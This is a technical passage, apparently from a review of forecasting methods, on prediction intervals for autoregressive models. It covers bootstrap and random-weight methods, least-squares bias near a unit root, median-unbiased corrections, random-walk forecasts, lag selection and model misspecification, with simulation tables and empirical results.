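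The coverage of Cao and colleagues' method comes close to the result of this calculation. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero applied the method to AR(1) series of 25 observations with a coefficient of 0.6. The calculation gives 92% for 24 residuals, and the simulated one-step coverage was 90.9% for normal innovations and 91.3% for skewed ones. Re-estimating the coefficients helps because it spreads the simulated values beyond the most extreme residuals.

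Rare large shocks make the problem worse, because a bootstrap can only draw shocks that are in its sample. In the contaminated case, there is about a 9% chance that 23 innovations include no large shocks. With n = 25 and a nominal level of 80%, the forward bootstrap covered only 69.5% of future values three steps ahead, three percentage points less than the standard interval.

Every repetition also draws from the same residuals. If they are 13% too small, all the simulated innovations are too small. The t multiple in the regression formula allows for this error, but the forward bootstrap has no equivalent. One remedy within the error method is to divide each simulated forecast error by the residual standard deviation of its own artificial series and multiply the resulting quantiles by the original s.

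The rescaling factor is slightly too small when the model has an intercept, because it corrects only for the p lag coefficients. For the AR(2) with 25 observations, the rescaled residuals are still about 2% too small on average.

The remaining cause is the bias of least squares, which makes the simulated series less persistent than the real one. *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models* (Clements and Taylor, 2001) and *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series* (Clements and Kim, 2007) therefore add bias corrections to the bootstrap.

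### Random weights instead of artificial series

In December 2025, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero proposed two methods that reweight the real series instead of simulating artificial ones. Each repetition gives every observation a random weight, for example from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and re-estimates the coefficients with those weights. Both methods replace least squares with least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the absolute misses instead of their squares and is less sensitive to extreme observations. One method takes quantiles of simulated future values and the other takes quantiles of simulated errors, using predictive residuals.

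They compared these methods with the earlier ones for AR(1) coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, samples from 25 to 1,000 observations and horizons of one to four steps. Each case had 500 series, with 1,000 future values per series. The table gives the percentage coverage of 95% intervals for a coefficient of 0.6 and n = 25. The skewed innovations have a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom.

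| Method | Normal, h = 1 | Normal, h = 3 | Skewed, h = 1 | Skewed, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 91.3 | 89.0 | 92.8 | 90.2 |
| Cao and colleagues | 90.9 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| Thombs and Schucany | 91.9 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 89.9 |
| Pascual, Romo and Ruiz | 91.9 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| Pan and Politis | 93.8 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 92.5 |
| Random weights, simulated values | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 93.4 |
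| Random weights, simulated errors | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

The standard errors are about 0.2 to 0.4 points. Without re-estimation, the bootstrap does slightly worse than the plug-in interval in every column. The forward and backward methods are about equally good when they include re-estimation. At one step with normal innovations, the forward version of Pan and Politis's method with predictive residuals gains about two points over Pascual and colleagues' method, and its intervals are 8% longer. By the leverage calculation, predictive residuals alone should make them about 7% longer, so the choice of residuals probably matters more here than the choice between simulated values and simulated errors.

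The random-weight methods have the best coverage at three steps. With normal innovations, switching Pascual and colleagues' method from least squares to least absolute deviations raises its coverage from 90.1% to 91.8%, and using random weights as well raises it to 93.2%. One likely reason for the second gain is that the weights are independent of the data, so the re-estimated coefficients centre roughly on the original ones, whereas coefficients from artificial series centre below them and repeat the bias. The better coverage requires longer intervals. With normal innovations, the random-weight intervals average 5.5 to 5.6 in length at three steps, compared with 4.78 for an interval based on the true model.

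Coverage falls for every method as the AR(1) coefficient rises, especially for forecasts four steps ahead. More lags also lower coverage. It was very low for some individual intervals in an AR(6) with 50 observations, though Novo and Sánchez-Sellero found their own methods less affected than the others.

They then tested the methods on half-yearly US unemployment rates from 1948 to 2025, fitting an AR(2) to a moving window of 50 observations. Four half-years ahead, the plug-in interval and Pascual and colleagues' bootstrap both contained 82.4% of the 102 outcomes, Pan and Politis's contained 88.2%, and the random-weight interval based on simulated values contained 92.2%. That last interval was also the longest, averaging 7.2 percentage points against 4.9 for the plug-in interval. Because the windows overlap heavily and a single recession affects several neighbouring forecasts, the 102 outcomes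 provide less evidence than 102 independent ones would.

The study's main subject is quantile autoregression, in which the coefficients depend on the size of the shock. For example, a price might return to its mean after most shocks but stay high after a large increase. Intervals based on constant coefficients fail on such series, and in the simulations their coverage got worse as the sample grew. The new quantile methods also re-estimate the coefficients, unlike an earlier method by Xiao. For a second-order model with normal quantiles, 50 observations and a nominal level of 90%, one-step coverage was 85.6% for Xiao's method and 88.3% for the better of the new ones.

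The choice of model strongly affected coverage for weekly US petrol prices. With windows of 600 observations and a nominal level of 95%, all the methods with constant coefficients covered less than 90% of outcomes at every horizon from one to four weeks. The quantile methods covered between 94% and 98%. Estimation error is small with 600 observations and four lags, so re-estimating the coefficients of the wrong model could not correct the low coverage. The extra flexibility of the quantile methods can lower coverage in short series that do not need it. For the ordinary AR(1) in the table, they covered only 86.9% and 90.4% at one step with normal innovations.

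In April 2026 the authors released an R package, qarPI, also titled *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, with functions for all of these methods. Its function for Pascual and colleagues' bootstrap uses least absolute deviations by default, so a user has to select least squares to reproduce the least squares results in the table.

### Outliers and nonlinear models

An outlier can damage a bootstrap interval because it distorts the estimated coefficients and adds its own residual to those that the simulation draws from. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (Beyaztas and Shang, 2020) reduces both effects by using an estimator that gives less weight to observations that fit the model badly, then shrinking their residuals by the same weights before resampling. In the paper's simulations with outliers, the resulting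 intervals were narrower than those from least squares and from other robust estimators, with competitive coverage.

Whether this is desirable depends on what caused the outliers. If a recording error produced a single extreme value, there is no reason to expect another. But in Pascual and colleagues' contaminated series, large shocks are a regular feature, occurring one time in ten. A method that shrinks them would make the interval too short on the side where large forecast errors are most likely.

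For nonlinear autoregressions, even the point forecast requires simulation. Setting future innovations to zero and iterating gives the expected value in a linear model, but generally not in a nonlinear one, because a nonlinear function's average generally differs from its value at the average input. Wu and Politis therefore simulate many future paths from the fitted model and average them. To simulate forecast errors, they repeat this averaging with the re-estimated model in every bootstrap repetition. The rest of the procedure is the forward bootstrap with the last p observed values. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* extends this method to models that leave the form of the function unspecified.

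## Strong persistence and long horizons

When the true coefficient is 0.9, the mean is unknown and there are 30 observations, a 90% plug-in interval for the value ten steps ahead covers that value only about 70% of the time. Widening the interval by formula recovers little of the lost coverage, because least squares tends to underestimate the coefficient and the formula uses the same low estimate.

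### Why least squares underestimates persistence

Fitting an AR(1) with an intercept amounts to regressing each value's deviation from the sample mean on the previous value's deviation. Medel and Pincheira (2015), in *The Out-of-sample Performance of an Exact Median-Unbiased Estimator*, trace the bias to a correlation between the lagged deviation and the innovation. If φ is positive, a positive innovation at date t raises all the later values and therefore the sample mean, which makes the value at date t − 1 lower relative to that mean. Positive innovations thus tend to follow values that are low relative to the sample mean, and negative ones tend to follow high values, so the series appears to return to its mean faster than it does.

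The sum of the lagged deviations times the innovations averages about −σ²/(1 − φ), and the sum of squared lagged deviations is about nσ²/(1 − φ²). Dividing one by the other gives a bias of −(1 + φ)/n from estimating the mean. There is also the bias of −2φ/n that arises even when the mean is known, because positive errors in the numerator of φ̂ tend to come with large denominators, and negative errors with small ones. The total bias is approximately

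−(1 + 3φ)/n

The approximation dates from the 1950s. *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias in first-order dynamic regression* (Kiviet and Phillips, 2009) extends the results of Kendall and White to the next order in 1/n and to other starting conditions.

For φ = 0.9 and n = 30, the bias is −3.7/30, or −0.12, so the estimate averages about 0.78. The table shows how this bias affects a 90% plug-in interval if σ = 1 and the interval is centred exactly.

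| Horizon h | Correct standard deviation | Standard deviation using 0.78 | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 88 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 84 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.58 | 77 |
| Very long | 2.29 | 1.59 | 74 |

At ten steps, the plug-in standard error is 26% too small. With φ = 0.5, the bias is two thirds as large, but the ten-step standard error is only 5% too small because the later ψ weights are close to zero. Individual estimates vary around 0.78, but this changes the result little, since estimates one standard error above and below the average give coverage of 85% and 71%, or 78% on average.

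The interval's centre is also inexact, because the mean and the coefficient are estimated. By the order-1/n formula, estimating them adds 1.91 to the innovation variance of 4.62, which lowers coverage from 77% to 69%. A forecaster who puts 0.78 into the same formula gets an estimation variance of only 0.60, and widening the interval to account for this raises coverage only to 74%.

### How the forecast can still be unbiased

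Ledolter (2009), in *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions*, found by simulation that the bias matters little for point forecasts but makes intervals too narrow beyond one step. Point forecasts are little affected because of symmetry. If the innovations have a symmetric distribution, a series that fluctuates around its mean is just as likely as its reflection in the mean, where every high value becomes an equally low one. Both series give the same φ̂, but their forecast errors have opposite signs, so the errors average to zero.

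Fuller and Hasza proved this result for the AR(1) in 1980. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, point out that it also holds for more lags and longer horizons. They find this particularly interesting given how biased the estimated coefficients can be. The result requires that the average exist, which for an AR(1) with an intercept means a horizon of at most n − 3.

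The errors cancel only when averaged over series that end above the mean and series that end below it. If a series with φ = 0.9 ends one standard deviation (2.29) above its mean, the correct ten-step forecast is 0.80 above the mean, but a coefficient of 0.78 gives 0.18. Gospodinov (1999), in *Median Unbiased Forecasts for Highly Persistent Autoregressive Processes*, says that multi-step forecasts near a unit root severely underpredict the expected future value. This is consistent with Fuller and Hasza's result, which averages over all the values at which a series might end. Gospodinov's description is more relevant to a forecaster, who knows where the series ended.

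Symmetry also fails if the innovations are skewed or if the series started far from its mean. For example, if a series starts far below its mean and climbs towards it, the mirror-image path is not equally likely. Magnus and Pesaran derived the exact forecast bias for such series in *The Bias of Forecasts from a First-Order Autoregression* (1991). They found that the bias does not change monotonically with the coefficient, the sample size or the horizon. But it is small relative to the variance of the forecast error.

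### Correcting the bias by formula or bootstrap

The simplest repair solves the bias formula for φ. If φ̂ averages φ − (1 + 3φ)/n, the corrected estimate is

(nφ̂ + 1)/(n − 3)

With n = 30, Kendall's correction turns an estimate of 0.78 back into 0.90. Ledolter studied this correction and one by Quenouille that needs no formula for the bias. Quenouille's method estimates the coefficient on the whole sample and on each half. The bias is about twice as large in a half-sample, so doubling the full-sample estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-sample estimates removes most of it.

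Kendall's correction has two drawbacks. It multiplies the standard error of the estimate by 30/27, an increase of 11%. It also turns any estimate above 0.867 into a coefficient above 1, which would happen in roughly one sample in eight if φ = 0.9. A coefficient above 1 implies an explosive series. With a coefficient of 1.03, the ten-step forecast multiplies the last deviation from the mean by 1.34, when the correct multiple for φ = 0.9 is 0.35.

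A bootstrap can estimate the bias for any number of lags by measuring how far the re-estimated coefficients fall, on average, below those used in the simulation. Starting from 0.78, the re-estimates would average about 0.67, so the corrected coefficient is 0.78 + 0.11 = 0.89. This is still slightly low because the bias is smaller at 0.78 than at the true value of 0.9. The ten-step standard deviation rises from 1.58 to 2.07, close to the correct 2.15. If the corrected model is explosive, the usual remedy is to shrink the correction in small steps until the model is stationary.

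Kim (2001), in *Bootstrap-After-Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models*, uses one bootstrap to estimate the bias in the coefficients and a second to construct the interval from the corrected coefficients. In Kim's simulations, formula-based and standard bootstrap intervals were often too narrow, especially with a unit root or near-unit root, and the bootstrap-after-bootstrap intervals did better in small samples. Kim's R package BootPR implements the method.

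Even an unbiased estimate of φ does not give an unbiased estimate of φʰ. For example, estimates of 0.8 and 1.0 average 0.9, whose tenth power is 0.35, but the tenth powers of the two estimates average 0.55. Clements and Taylor therefore tried two corrections, one for the coefficients and one for the nonlinear functions of the coefficients that produce multi-step forecasts.

Simulating the bias takes time, particularly if the forecaster chooses the number of lags again in every repetition. Kim's *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators* (2004) replaces the first bootstrap with a correction that takes far less computing and removes the bias in long series. The correction substantially improved the intervals, most clearly in small samples, near a unit root and in models with many lags.

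Bias correction may also improve point forecasts. Kim's *Forecasting autoregressive time series with bias-corrected parameter estimators* (2003) found improvements near a unit root, whereas Ledolter found that the bias made little difference. The results probably differ partly because Kim's models included a linear time trend, which increases the size of the bias to about −(2 + 4φ)/n. For φ = 0.9 and n = 30, the bias is about −0.19, compared with −0.12 without the trend.

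An experiment on a related problem suggests that interval coverage can remain too low after a bias correction. *Impulse Response Inference for Matrix Autoregressions* (2026) constructs 95% confidence intervals for impulse responses, which play the role of the ψ weights in models with several series. For a model of 12 series arranged in a 3 × 4 matrix, with 100 observations and persistence of 0.99, intervals from the delta method had coverage as low as 65%. Centring them on bias-corrected estimates raised coverage to between 86% and 90%. The coverage of prediction intervals should be less sensitive to errors in the ψ weights, because those errors affect only part of the interval.

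### When the horizon grows with the sample

More data helps if the persistence and the horizon stay the same. With 300 observations instead of 30, the ten-step standard error for φ = 0.9 is only about 4% too small. But forecasters with longer series often have more persistent data, such as monthly instead of annual figures, and forecast more steps ahead. With φ = 0.99, n = 300 and h = 100, the plug-in standard error is 30% too small. Coverage with a correct centre is 75%, slightly below the 77% for φ = 0.9, n = 30 and h = 10.

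Econometricians study this situation by writing the coefficient as φ = 1 − c/n, with c fixed. In both examples, c is 3 and the horizon is a third of the sample. As n grows, the coefficient approaches 1 as fast as its estimate becomes more precise, so the forecaster never learns c. An estimate of 0.78 from 30 observations implies a c of 6.7 instead of 3, and errors of this size in c are typical however long the series is.

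In *The Behavior of Forecast Errors from a Nearly Integrated AR(1) Model* (1999), Kemp applied this approach to forecasts from a model without an intercept, with a horizon that grows in proportion to the sample size. The forecast error is then the sum of an innovation part and an estimation part, which become independent in long series. The innovation part is a sum of many future shocks, so it is close to normal, and its standard deviation grows like √n. The estimation part is (φʰ − φ̂ʰ)yₙ. The last value, yₙ, also grows like √n, and the difference between the two powers does not shrink, because c remains uncertain. The estimation part is therefore never negligible, and its distribution is skewed because φ̂ is raised to the power h.

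Adding the two variances still gives the variance of the whole error, but that error is not normal, so the normal multiple gives the wrong interval. The variance of the estimation part also depends on c, which cannot be estimated reliably from the data. *Local Projections or VARs?* (2025) makes a similar point about impulse responses. At long horizons φ̂ʰ is so nonlinear in φ̂ that the usual linear approximation is inaccurate, and near a unit root φ̂ itself is not normal. Confidence intervals from separate regressions for each horizon, with an extra lag added, are more reliable in these cases. Direct forecasts also avoid raising φ̂ to a power, though their estimation part is usually larger when the model is correct.

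Under the same theory, a standard bootstrap cannot fully correct the bias because it simulates from the fitted model, and therefore from the wrong c. As Gospodinov notes, the distribution of the forecast error depends on c even in the limit, so a longer series does not remove the problem.

### Median-unbiased estimates and forecasts

In 1993, Andrews proposed a correction that does not rely on the fitted model being close to the truth. For each possible coefficient φ, the forecaster computes m(φ), the median of the least squares estimates from series with that coefficient. The corrected estimate is the φ for which m(φ) equals the least squares estimate actually obtained. If the least squares estimate is above m(1), the median under a unit root, the corrected estimate is exactly 1. The corrected estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is too high as often as it is too low.

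If an estimate of a positive φ is above the true value half the time, then its tenth power and the standard deviation calculated from it are also above their true values half the time. The resulting intervals are too wide about as often as they are too narrow, and they can be very wide. For example, if φ = 0.9 and the estimate reaches the cap of 1, the standard deviation at ten steps is 3.16 instead of 2.15, so the interval is 47% too long.

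Gospodinov applies the idea to the forecast instead of the coefficient. The method uses a grid of candidate values around the least squares forecast. For each candidate, it approximates the median forecast that least squares would give, using series simulated backwards from the last p observed values. The corrected forecast is the candidate whose median equals the original least squares forecast. The correction does not rely on the fitted model alone, because the grid covers a range of candidates. In Gospodinov's experiments, the corrected forecasts were close to median-unbiased and compared well in accuracy with several common methods.

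Medel and Pincheira tested Andrews's estimator on AR(1) series with coefficients from 0.90 to 0.99, samples of 50 to 200 and horizons of up to 120 steps. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from least squares in about 95% of cases. The experiment exaggerates this advantage in two ways. First, Medel and Pincheira searched for the corrected coefficient on a grid from 0.20 to 0.01 below the true one, so it could never exceed the true value. A real forecaster doesn't know the true value and can't set this limit. Second, with 50 observations, the least-squares errors at the longest horizons were so large that the ratio of the Andrews errors to them was practically zero. The mean squared error of least squares is infinite beyond the 23rd step at this sample size, so those ratios reflect a few explosive estimates rather than typical performance.

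The experiment also shows that the bias formula understates the bias near a unit root. With φ = 0.99 and n = 50, the formula gives −0.08, but the largest median bias Medel and Pincheira found with those values was −0.097.

Clements and Kim provide the most direct comparison for prediction intervals. They combined the bootstrap with three alternatives to plain least squares for highly persistent series: a bootstrap bias correction, an approximately median-unbiased estimator by Andrews and Chen for models with several lags, and an estimator by Roy and Fuller that adjusts least squares according to how close the series appears to be to a unit root. All three gave better intervals than the uncorrected bootstrap, and Roy and Fuller's was generally the best. Clements and Kim then tested that estimator with the number of lags chosen from the data.

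All these corrections need an assumption about how the series began. *Initial-Condition-Robust Inference in Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that confidence intervals for φ can have coverage far below the nominal level when that assumption is wrong. Across 50 simulated cases with highly variable starting values and various patterns of changing volatility, an existing 95% interval had coverage between 24.1% and 93.5%, with 79% or less in a quarter of the cases. The paper proposes an interval that allows for any starting value, and a median-unbiased version of it, but does not study forecasts.

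### Imposing a unit root

A forecaster can also avoid the bias by assuming a random walk instead of estimating the coefficient. Every forecast then equals the last observed value, and the variance of the h-step forecast error is h times the variance of the one-step changes.

Assuming a random walk can work well even if the assumption is wrong. For a stationary AR(1) with φ = 0.9, the actual ten-step error of the random walk forecast has a standard deviation of 2.62. The order-1/n formula gives 2.56 for the AR(1) estimated from 30 observations, so the random walk forecast is almost as accurate. The random walk formula overstates the standard deviation of its own error, giving 3.24, so its 90% interval has coverage of 96%, compared with about 70% for the plug-in interval.

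The interval becomes less useful as the horizon grows, because it keeps widening while the actual error levels off. At 50 steps, the interval is based on an error standard deviation of 7.3, more than twice the actual 3.2. Franses and Kleibergen (1996) also note that, at long horizons, models with a unit root give much wider intervals than models that return to a trend.

Medel and Pincheira prove that random walk forecasts are unbiased for any stationary series, with a mean squared error of at most four times the variance of the series. In their simulations, the random walk had its largest advantage over Andrews's estimator with φ = 0.99, 50 observations and a horizon of 12, where the estimator's reported error was 22% higher. With φ = 0.90, 200 observations and a horizon of 36, the estimator's error was 47% lower than the random walk's. They suggest using Andrews's estimator for coefficients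 of 0.90 to 0.95 and an equally weighted average of the two forecasts for higher coefficients.

Their table probably shows ratios of mean squared errors, not of root mean squared errors as labelled. In a stationary AR(1) with positive φ, the best forecast's root mean squared error is at least 71% of the random walk's, even when the parameters are known, yet several reported ratios are close to 0.54. Such ratios are possible for mean squared errors, where the lower limit is 50%. The 22% disadvantage in mean squared error would then be about 10% in root mean squared error.

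Other evidence is mixed. In simulations, *Forecasting unstable processes* found that wrongly imposing a unit root seriously harmed long-term forecasts, while using the wrong number of lags mattered little. On Taiwanese data, imposing a unit root helped in some cases and hurt in others. *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)* (2004) derives the long-horizon error distributions with and without an imposed unit root for φ = 1 − c/n, to find thresholds for choosing between the two methods. The choice then depends on c, which the forecaster cannot estimate well.

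### Forecasts of averages over decades

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested such methods on 136 annual series covering about 150 years. The series measure ten variables, such as GDP growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. Starting with 48 years of data and moving forward a year at a time, they constructed 68% prediction intervals for the average of each variable over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. For the AR(1), they used a bias-adjusted coefficient and switched to a random walk whenever the estimate reached 1.

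Averages over long periods are hard to forecast even without persistence. If the values are independent, the average of the next 50 has a variance of σ²/50, while a mean estimated from 48 observations has a variance of σ²/48. Estimation therefore contributes about as much to the forecast error as future shocks do. A 68% interval that ignored estimation error would have only 51% coverage.

Lunsford and West divided the variables into plausibly stationary ones, such as growth and inflation, and plausibly non-stationary ones, such as interest rates. The table shows median coverage in percent.

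| Years ahead | AR(1), stationary | Random walk, stationary | AR(1), non-stationary | Random walk, non-stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 95 | 55 | 70 |
| 25 | 66 | 98 | 40 | 72 |
| 50 | 54 | 100 | 31 | 78 |

For the stationary variables, the bias-adjusted AR(1) intervals have coverage close to 68% at horizons up to 25 years. The random walk intervals cover far too much, as in the calculation for φ = 0.9, and at ten years they are typically more than four times as long as the AR(1) intervals. For the non-stationary variables, the AR(1) intervals cover too little even with the bias adjustment, because any estimate of φ below 1 implies that the series will return to its mean.

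Coverage varied widely around the medians. For the non-stationary variables, the random walk's median coverage of 72% at 25 years looks good, but coverage for the middle half of the series ranged from 39% to 84%. At 50 years, the AR(1)'s coverage ranged from 28% to 80% for the middle half of the stationary variables. Lunsford and West conclude that no model is well calibrated at 50 years.

They also compared Winkler scores. A Winkler score is the length of the interval plus a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside it. For the non-stationary variables, the random walk and the AR(1) had almost the same median score at ten years, and the AR(1)'s was slightly better at 25 and 50 years. The random walk's better coverage therefore came largely from longer intervals. A model by Müller and Watson averages over different degrees of persistence, so the forecaster doesn't have to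 decide whether there is a unit root. Its coverage and scores were similar to the AR(1)'s.

The forecasts overlap heavily, so they provide less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of series. Each series contains at most ten separate ten-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. Lunsford and West chose 68% intervals because 150 years of data provide too few outcomes in the tails to check 90% or 95% intervals.

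## Uncertainty outside the two parts, and when the correction matters

An interval that allows for both future innovations and estimated coefficients can still be too narrow, because it assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right model, including the number of lags, and that the series will keep following it after the sample ends. Rob Hyndman's blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow*, reposted on R-bloggers, lists the choice of model and the continuation of the process as separate sources of uncertainty. Some statisticians think these two sources matter so much more than the estimation of coefficients that correcting for the latter is hardly worthwhile.

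### Choosing the number of lags

Forecasters usually choose the number of lags from the same data, often with AIC. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, simulated series of 120 observations and found that AIC chose the right order 72% of the time for an AR(1) with coefficient 0.85, and 53% of the time for an AR(3).

More data does not stop AIC from adding needless lags. AIC adds one when its estimated coefficient is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is as likely with 10,000 observations as with 100. But a needless lag does less harm in a longer series, because its estimated coefficient tends to be closer to zero. AIC also becomes less likely to leave out a lag that matters. If the true order is finite, the effect of choosing the order therefore fades as the series grows, as the estimation part does.

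Correction formulas treat the order as fixed, so in short series they understate this effect. They add σ²/n to the forecast error variance for a needless lag, but AIC includes such a lag only when its estimate happens to be large, and in those samples the lag adds about 3.6σ²/n on average. With 30 observations, that is 12% of the innovation variance instead of 3%. Searching over orders also makes the fit look better than it is, so the residuals tend to be too small.

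A bootstrap can allow for the choice of lag order by running AIC again on every artificial series. Kim's *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive models of unknown or infinite lag order* (2002) compares bootstrap and formula-based intervals when AIC chooses the order. As in Kim's 2001 study, the bootstrap-after-bootstrap did best, especially in small samples and near a unit root. However, repeating the selection cannot correct every mistake, because all the artificial series come from the model that AIC chose for the real data. If that model omits a relevant lag, the artificial series will not reflect that lag's effect.

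Choosing whether to difference the series may matter more than choosing the number of lags. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) describes a simulation of 10,000 series that needed differencing once, each with 90 observations for fitting and ten for testing. When the program knew the correct orders, coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When it had to choose the orders and the number of differences, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further as the horizon grew. The post's author suspects that the choice of differencing mainly caused this.

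### A wrong model

Lee and Scholtes also fitted incorrect models on purpose. The table shows the percentage coverage of their 80% plug-in intervals, with 120 observations and normal innovations.

| True series | Fitted model | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | AR(1) | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | AR(3) | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| AR(3) | AR(3) | 77.9 | 78.1 |
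| AR(3) | AR(1) | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | Random walk | 79.6 | 91.6 |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | AR(1), with 1 added to every forecast | 59.5 | 68.7 |

Using the wrong number of lags changed coverage by less than a percentage point in these cases, while a mistake about the unit root changed it by many percentage points for forecasts ten steps ahead.

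Lee and Scholtes count both mistakes about the unit root as wrong models, but more data would correct only one of them. The AR(1) fitted to a random walk covers too little because it underestimates persistence, and at a fixed horizon that shortfall fades as the series grows. A random walk model fitted to a stationary series has no coefficient to estimate, so its intervals stay too wide however many observations there are. It is also hard to tell which model is right. The Dickey–Fuller test, a standard unit-root test, failed to reject a unit root in about 70% of the simulated AR(1) series.

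The coefficients of a wrong model generally converge as data accumulate, but to values that only approximate the true process. The estimation part then shrinks to zero, while the approximation error remains.

This error can be much larger than any in the table. Chatfield describes how Draper compared ten econometric models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The forecasts were often very different, and none of the models' intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future given a single model made up only about 20% of the total predictive variance. One remedy is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's predictive distribution by the probability that the model is correct. The combined distribution accounts for disagreement between the models, but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

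### Change after the sample ends

Even a correct model with known coefficients can give intervals with the wrong coverage if the process changes. If a 90% interval for a date far ahead is exactly right for a stationary series, and the mean then shifts by one standard deviation of the series, coverage falls to 74%. A longer sample from before the shift would not help, because it would only improve the estimate of the old mean.

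Chatfield's examples of sudden change include the oil crisis of 1973 and the Gulf War of 1990. He doubts that any method of computing intervals will succeed after such a change. The 2009 drop in British and Spanish growth may be another example. It fell outside Helske and Nyblom's intervals, with or without a correction for parameter estimation.

### The case for leaving the estimation part out

Chatfield argues that parameter estimation probably matters less than outliers or the choice of a wrong model. In one of his examples, a stationary AR(2) and a model with a unit root both fitted the data plausibly, but their intervals differed in width by much more than parameter uncertainty could explain. He generally prefers the plug-in formula because it is simple, but at 80% or 90% instead of 95%, and with its assumptions stated.

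Software often omits the estimation part by default. According to R Documentation's *Forecast from ARIMA fits*, the standard errors from R's basic ARIMA forecasting function exclude uncertainty in the ARMA and regression coefficients. The page cites a 1993 textbook by Harvey for the view that the effect of this omission is small.

SAS's *Predicted Values*, a page of the software's manual updated in June 2025, describes a partial correction. The AUTOREG procedure uses a t multiple and allows for error in the regression coefficients, including the intercept, but not in the autoregressive coefficients. According to the manual, the resulting limits are "likely to be somewhat too narrow", and the effect might be appreciable in small samples.

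The defaults in R and SAS can give quite different intervals. For the worked series with an estimated mean, the half-width of a 90% interval ten steps ahead is 2.73 with R's plug-in formula and 3.14 with SAS's adjustments. Including the error in the autoregressive coefficient, which SAS omits, would raise the half-width only to 3.18. At one step, the three half-widths are 1.645, 1.73 and 1.77, so the omission matters relatively more there.

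A further objection to the correction is the computing time it takes. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, forecast averages over long periods. In one of their methods, a bootstrap for models with long memory and changing variance, they did not re-estimate the parameters in each repetition because they considered the improvement minor and the computing time high. They cite work by Pascual and colleagues on GARCH models, in which coverage was similar with and without parameter uncertainty. This explains their choice but does not test the correction in short autoregressions.

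In the same paper, Chudý and colleagues also show that estimation error can matter even with 260 observations. They simulated an AR(1) with coefficient 0.6 and computed nominal 90% intervals for the average of the next 130 values. Intervals from a simple formula that ignores error in the estimated mean covered the average 76.4% of the time. These intervals were 12% too narrow, which alone would lower coverage only to about 85%. Error in the estimated mean explains the rest.

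### When the correction matters

The table shows how much estimation adds to the standard deviation of the forecast error, according to the order-1/n formula. All the models have an estimated mean.

| Model and horizon | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.8, one step | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AR(4), one step | 8% | 2% | 0.8% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.8, ten steps | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.9, ten steps | 19% | 6% | 2% |

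With 300 observations, the correction is not worth making in any of the four cases, as the sceptics argue. With 30, it is worth making in all but the first, where the t multiple still adds another 3% to the width of a 90% interval. These figures also leave out the bias of the estimated ψ weights, which matters most in the last row.

Other, larger errors weaken the case for the correction but do not remove it. In the worked series, estimation adds 13% to the standard deviation at ten steps. If a wrong model and later changes doubled the rest of the error variance, estimation would still add about 7%. A forecaster who suspects that the process has changed may also discard the older observations, which shortens the sample and increases the estimation part.

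The correction also takes little computation for autoregressions. It needs only standard regression output for one-step forecasts and, at most, seconds of simulation for longer horizons. Chudý and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to avoid repeatedly refitting much more complicated models.

Hyndman's post describes an even easier case, a random walk with drift, in which the series changes by a constant plus an innovation at each step. The estimated drift is the average of the n − 1 observed changes. An h-step forecast adds this estimate h times, so its error is multiplied by h, and the forecast error variance is hσ²(1 + h/(n − 1)) instead of hσ². In the post's example, with 50 observations and a horizon of 40, the correct interval is 35% wider than the plug-in interval. The R function rwf includes the uncertainty in the drift, but Arima omits it for the same model.

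### Coverage on real data

In 2002, Hyndman and co-authors compared intervals with later observations and found that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may have coverage of only 71% to 87%, according to the R-bloggers post. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, their standard deviation would have to be 1.3 to 1.85 times what the formula assumes to produce this coverage. Estimation alone rarely has such a large effect in the table above. Exponential smoothing models are not autoregressions, and the study measures all the causes of low coverage together, so it does not show how much a correction for estimation would help.

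*Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) compared errors from fitting a model with errors in forecasts made afterwards, and found quite large differences that varied somewhat. Estimating the parameters causes some difference even if the model is correct. For an AR(1) with an intercept and 30 observations, it makes forecast errors about 7% larger than residuals. Chatfield cites neural networks whose one-step errors on new data had about twice the standard deviation of their fitting errors. By the same calculation, estimation could explain that ratio only if the model had about six parameters for every ten observations.

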